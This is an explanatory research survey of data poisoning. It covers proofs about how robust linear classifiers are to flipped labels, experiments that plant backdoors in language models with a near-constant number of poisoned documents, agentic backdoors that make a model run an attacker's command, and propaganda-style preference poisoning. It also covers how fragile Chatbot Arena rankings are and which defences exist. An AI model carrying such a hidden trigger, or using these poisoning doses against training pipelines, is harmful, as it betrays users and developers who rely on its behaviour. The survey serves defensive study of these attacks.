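Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, assume the adversary knows that the victim will train a linear classifier, but not how. They define robustness as the smallest number of training labels the adversary must flip so that some linear classifier fits all the training labels and gives a chosen test point the label the adversary wants. In a dataset of thousands of handwritten digits, flipping two labels was enough for such a classifier to label one image of a 0 as a 4.

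They prove that computing this number is NP-complete by reducing to it the problem of finding the fewest points in a network that touch every link. Each point of the network becomes a training example labelled −1, and each link becomes an example labelled +1 that combines its two endpoints. They choose the test point so that giving it the label −1 requires flipping the label of at least one endpoint of every link. For a triangle, this takes two flips.

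The published proof sketch works only for classifiers without an intercept. With an intercept of −1 and every weight equal to 0.9, all the examples and the test point get the required labels without any flips. Adding many copies of an all-zero input labelled +1 repairs the proof, because a classifier with a negative intercept would then make too many errors. The problem is NP-complete even if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false.

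For small datasets, a mixed-integer solver can find the exact number by looking for the classifier that gives the test point the wanted label and disagrees with the fewest training labels. For larger datasets, Gupta and colleagues split the data into parts, solve each part separately and add up the results. The sum is a valid lower bound because the best classifier for the whole dataset must disagree with at least the minimum number of labels in every part. But the parts can't be too small. With 16 features, a linear classifier can fit almost any labels on 16 training points and the test point together, so parts of that size add nothing to the bound.

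Gupta and colleagues ran their tool on 15 public datasets and reported average robustness as low as 3%. This number is a guarantee for a prediction only if the victim's classifier fits all its training labels. If the victim instead picks a classifier with the fewest training errors, half as many flips can be enough to change the prediction, as under nasty noise.

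## How much corrupted data does it take to change a large language model?

The exact methods handle linear models trained on a few hundred data points. For language models with billions of parameters, most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers corrupt the training data and see what the model learns. These experiments can show that a certain amount of corruption is enough to change a model, but not that a smaller amount is harmless.

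Developers train large language models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text, much of it from the open web. In post-training, developers use smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests.

### 250 documents

Earlier work on pretraining measured the attacker's share of the data as a percentage. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues planted several backdoors by controlling 0.1% of the pretraining data, but they trained models of every size on the same amount of text. In practice, larger models get more text, so an attack that needs a fixed percentage of that text becomes harder as models grow.

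*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attackers need to corrupt a fixed percentage of the training data. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model saw about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of clean text, to separate the effect of data from that of model size. They used three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 72 models.

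The attack counted as a success if adding the phrase to the prompt raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is higher for less predictable text. With 250 corrupted documents, models of every size ended up with a rise of more than 200, although the largest had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

The pattern also held for a second behaviour, switching from English to German, in an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In fine-tuning experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success. Without the trigger, the models behaved normally, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model's scores on standard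 benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point.

These behaviours are simple, and even the largest model was small by current standards. So the result is strong evidence about one kind of backdoor over a twentyfold range of model sizes, but weaker evidence about other behaviours or much larger models.

### Why clean text may not dilute the poison

Clean documents almost never contain the trigger phrase, so they hardly affect what the model learns to do after it. Poisoned documents are a tiny share of the dataset, but they make up nearly all of the documents that contain the phrase.

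A model with one relevant parameter shows how this can work. Suppose w affects the output only when the trigger is present, and w = 1 produces the attacker's behaviour. Let poisoned documents make up a share ε of the data, each with loss (1 − w)²/2, and add a penalty λw²/2. The part of the training loss that depends on w is

ε(1 − w)²/2 + λw²/2,

which has its minimum at w = ε/(ε + λ). Without the penalty, the minimum is at w = 1 for any positive ε, so a single document would be enough if training continued all the way to the minimum. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. With λ = 10⁻⁷, these shares put the minimum at 0.997 and 0.94, which is almost the same behaviour. With λ = 10⁻⁴, they put it at 0.26 and 0.016, so clean data would dilute the poison after all.

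Real training stops before it reaches the minimum. If each poisoned document moves w by about the same small amount, the total movement depends on the number of poisoned documents, not on how much clean text lies between them. Souly and colleagues similarly suggest that a model needs a certain number of consecutive training steps on poisoned data. In support, they found that a model needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained many of them. They leave the explanation to further work.

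### From a fraction to a count

If 250 documents are enough at every size, judging a budget stated as a fraction of the training data requires converting it into a number of documents. The table does this for a budget of 0.0001% of tokens, using the poisoned documents' average length of 1,680 tokens. The last row is hypothetical.

| Training data | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents within a 0.0001% budget |
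|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600 million parameters) | 0.0035% | 7 |
| 40 billion tokens (2 billion parameters) | 0.0011% | 24 |
| 140 billion tokens (7 billion parameters) | 0.0003% | 83 |
| 260 billion tokens (13 billion parameters) | 0.00016% | 155 |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.000004% | 6,000 |

A guarantee for this budget would not cover the known attack on any of the four models. On 10 trillion tokens, the same percentage would cover 24 times as many documents as the attack used, so the guarantee would be much stronger but also much harder to achieve. If the attack keeps needing the same number of documents as datasets grow, ordinary training violates any fixed-fraction guarantee against this backdoor once the dataset is large enough. In this respect, ordinary training resembles the mean, which one bad value can ruin however many good values there are.

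Error bounds that shrink with ε can be misleading here. For the largest model, √ε is about 0.0013, so a robust estimator can keep its error in an average to roughly a thousandth of a standard deviation. Even then, the model's response to one phrase can change completely, because the phrase contributes almost nothing to the average.

### The count depends on the behaviour

An attack on a model that acts as an agent needs far more data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained them on clean data to operate a computer's command line. The backdoor was meant to make the model run an attacker's command. The researchers gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced the command.

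With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was zero in all five runs. With 2,500, it was at most 1.4%. With 50,000 documents and the same type of trigger, it was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each model was trained on an amount of text suited to its size. The effect of the same number of poisoned documents therefore differed between model sizes, but each of these figures comes from a single run. At a higher dose, three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model that differed only in their random seed had success rates between 3.8% and 20%.

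Fine-tuning experiments also give very different thresholds. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found across 161 runs that the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share, and that no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750, even when they made up 49% of the data. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a different backdoor worked reliably with about 23 poisoned examples in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 15 or fewer in a 7-billion-parameter model. The threshold for one behaviour and training method is therefore a poor guide to the threshold for another.

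The number of poisoned tokens also helps to explain results reported as percentages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models to favour one of two competing companies. When poison made up 0.001% of the tokens, the preference rose by 3.0 percentage points in a model with 65 million parameters and by 11.2 in one with 1.3 billion. The larger model was trained on 20 times as much data, and therefore on 20 times as much poison. Runs with similar amounts of poison gave similar results. About 260,000 poisoned tokens raised the preference by 9.5 points in the smallest model, and about 284,000 raised it by 11.1 points in a model with 709 million parameters, even though they made up a ten times smaller fraction of the larger model's data.

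### Does clean post-training remove the effect?

The evidence conflicts on whether backdoors survive later training. Zhang and colleagues found that a backdoor for producing gibberish survived post-training, while backdoors for answering harmful requests mostly did not. Evan Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors survived safety training more often in larger models, but the researchers had planted those backdoors by fine-tuning rather than in pretraining. Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive, in a test with relatively small models and only supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers).

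Hu and colleagues used a fuller training sequence that included supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, about 500,000 documents. With the more effective of two triggers, the final success rate averaged 13% for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. All three were trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text, so the increase came from model size. Models trained without poison never produced the command.

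Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend. Poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining tokens raised the preference for one company by 18.6 to 20.7 percentage points at every model size. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of this shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

The difference may come from the behaviours tested. A preference between companies affects answers to ordinary questions, which clean fine-tuning can influence directly, whereas a backdoor affects answers only when its trigger appears, and clean data rarely contain the trigger. But nobody has tested both behaviours in the same models with the same post-training, and Graf and colleagues' largest model was a third the size of Hu and colleagues'.

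### Random corruption and distance moved

Random corruption mainly harms average performance. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, randomly corrupted a fraction ε of the pretraining data and found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text was roughly proportional to a power of ε. They corrupted larger fractions than the backdoor studies did, and they did not compare equal amounts of random and targeted poison.

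The same inverse-Hessian formula as before describes how far the minimum moves. If a share ε of the data comes from a poisoned distribution, the minimum moves by −εH⁻¹g to first order, where H is the Hessian and g is the poisoned gradient minus the clean gradient, both taken at the old minimum.

The loss on clean data is flat at its minimum, so it rises only in proportion to ε². In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents make up a share of the training data about 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. If H and g stayed the same, the displacement would also be about 22 times smaller, and the rise in clean loss about 470 times smaller.

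The formula is accurate only if ε is small compared with the curvature. For the parameter w in the earlier example, it gives ε/λ. With λ = 10⁻⁷ and the largest model's ε, this is 16, while the true value is 0.94. A direction that only the trigger uses is almost flat on clean data, so the formula can be very inaccurate there.

Halder and colleagues found that the damage to their language models did not follow the predicted ε² law. The exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. They hypothesize that the loss has many directions with very little curvature, and that training stops before the parameters have moved far along the flattest ones.

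Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solve a small model exactly and find a similar split between average performance and hidden behaviour. As the poisoned fraction π approaches zero, accuracy on clean inputs changes only in proportion to π². To keep working, the trigger's strength must grow in proportion to π^(−1/2) if the model cannot learn new features, and π^(−1/4) if it can. Cutting the poisoned fraction by a factor of 20 would require a trigger 4.5 times as strong without feature learning, or 2.1 times as strong with it. In both cases, a trigger of fixed strength needs a fixed fraction of poisoned data, so this theory alone does not imply that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough for a training set of any size.

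The main backdoor experiments measured outputs rather than how far the parameters moved. If the output on a given input changes by at most K per unit of parameter movement, then changing that output by c requires moving the parameters by at least c/K. When K is large, a tiny movement can be enough. The direction of movement can also matter more than its length, as seen in the basins in language models.

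A bound on displacement tight enough to preserve the model's output on every input would rule out backdoors. Souly and colleagues implanted backdoors with 250 poisoned documents, so ordinary training of the models they tested cannot satisfy such a bound when an adversary can add that many.

### Two votes at the top of a ranking

Rankings of language models allow a more direct test, because the parameters are the models' scores. On the public website Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two models' answers. The usual method gives each model i a score θᵢ and assumes that model i beats model j with probability s(θᵢ − θⱼ), where s is the same function as in preference training. The scores that make the recorded votes most probable minimise a convex training loss.

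In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for small sets of votes whose removal changes the leader of a ranking. They chose the votes using Broderick and colleagues' influence scores, then refitted the ranking without those votes.

| Ranking | Votes dropped to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human judges | 2 of 57,477 | 0.0035% |
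| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, the top two models were both versions of GPT-4. In each of the two dropped votes, one of them had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Dropping three votes changed which models were in the top five.

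Removing two votes can hardly change a model's score. Suppose a model has 10,000 votes and wins about 70% of its comparisons. If the other scores stay fixed, removing two losses in comparisons it had a 90% chance of winning raises its score by about 0.0009, while the standard error is about 0.022. The top two models must therefore have been practically tied for such a small change to swap them. A small change in scores can move a model a whole place in the ranking, much as a small change in the loss function can change which of two nearly equal minima is lowest.

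Near-ties at the top may not fully explain the fragility. Huang and colleagues also found rankings in which confidence intervals had identified a single leader, but after dropping a small fraction of votes, that leader was no longer alone in first place. They suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. Dropping 17 of 109,892 basketball games also changed the top team in a similar ranking, so the fragility is not limited to language models.

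As in the regression audits, the search may have missed smaller sets. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. They also cite work showing that a few hundred deliberately placed votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top of the ranking.

### What defenders can do

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, groups defences by when they act. Developers can remove suspicious data before training, limit the influence of bad data during training, or look for backdoors and try to remove them afterwards.

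Filtering is harder when the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays constant as the dataset grows. If an attacker gets 2,500 poisoned documents into a dataset and a filter removes 90% of them, the remaining 250 would still be enough for the gibberish backdoor. To leave fewer than 100, the filter would have to remove more than 96%. If the dataset has 260 million documents and the filter wrongly rejects 1% of the clean ones, it also discards about 2.6 million good documents.

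Knowing where text came from can help when its content looks normal. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages that anyone can edit or add to without logging in, treating text from visitors separately, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. They also tested rewriting the training text automatically, as some developers already do. Rewriting removed gibberish and other unnatural poison but preserved about two thirds of the false or biased claims.

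In Souly and colleagues' experiments, training on more clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data. Voting among separately trained models can certify a prediction against poisoning, but certifying it against 250 added documents would take at least 501 models that all agree.

Hu and colleagues recommend checking what an agent does as well as what it learned. A developer can restrict its permissions, run it in an isolated environment and require a person to approve risky commands. These measures limit the harm from a backdoor even if corrupted data has changed the model's parameters and nobody knows the trigger. They protect less against biased advice, which involves no unusual action to block.

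### The UK Alignment Project's questions

The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, treats poisoned data as a problem of worst-case safety. *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda, lists a poisoned data point or gradient among the single errors that could cause serious harm. It argues that evidence about average behaviour gives little assurance if an attacker can force a model into rare but unsafe states.

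The agenda treats some relevant questions as established research. One is whether a model of training can predict how sensitive the weights are to the training data. Another is which data a developer would have to remove, at minimum, to suppress a harmful capability, which resembles the search for influential votes or households. The agenda also calls for training methods that reliably remove backdoors.

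AISI lists other questions for which it knows of no prior work:

- When corrupted data, adversarial gradients or changed settings disturb training, can a theory based on a few large-scale variables predict whether training will recover or diverge?
- Can theory connect the amount of influence an adversary has to the severity of the worst resulting failure?
- If someone finds a harmful input after deployment, how much extra data or change to the parameters would provably rule it out without retraining from scratch?
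- How quickly do models forget safety constraints during further fine-tuning, and can anyone prove an upper limit on that rate?

The first question has partial answers for simpler models. For a strongly convex loss, the earlier curvature bound limits how far corrupted data can move the minimum, and gradient descent on clean data will return to the old minimum. Neither guarantee extends to a network with many minima and nearly flat directions.

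A bound on the average loss is not enough to answer the second question. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a billion, even a disastrous response to it barely changes the average. A useful theory would have to bound the harm from individual outputs, including those for inputs that the clean training data never covered.
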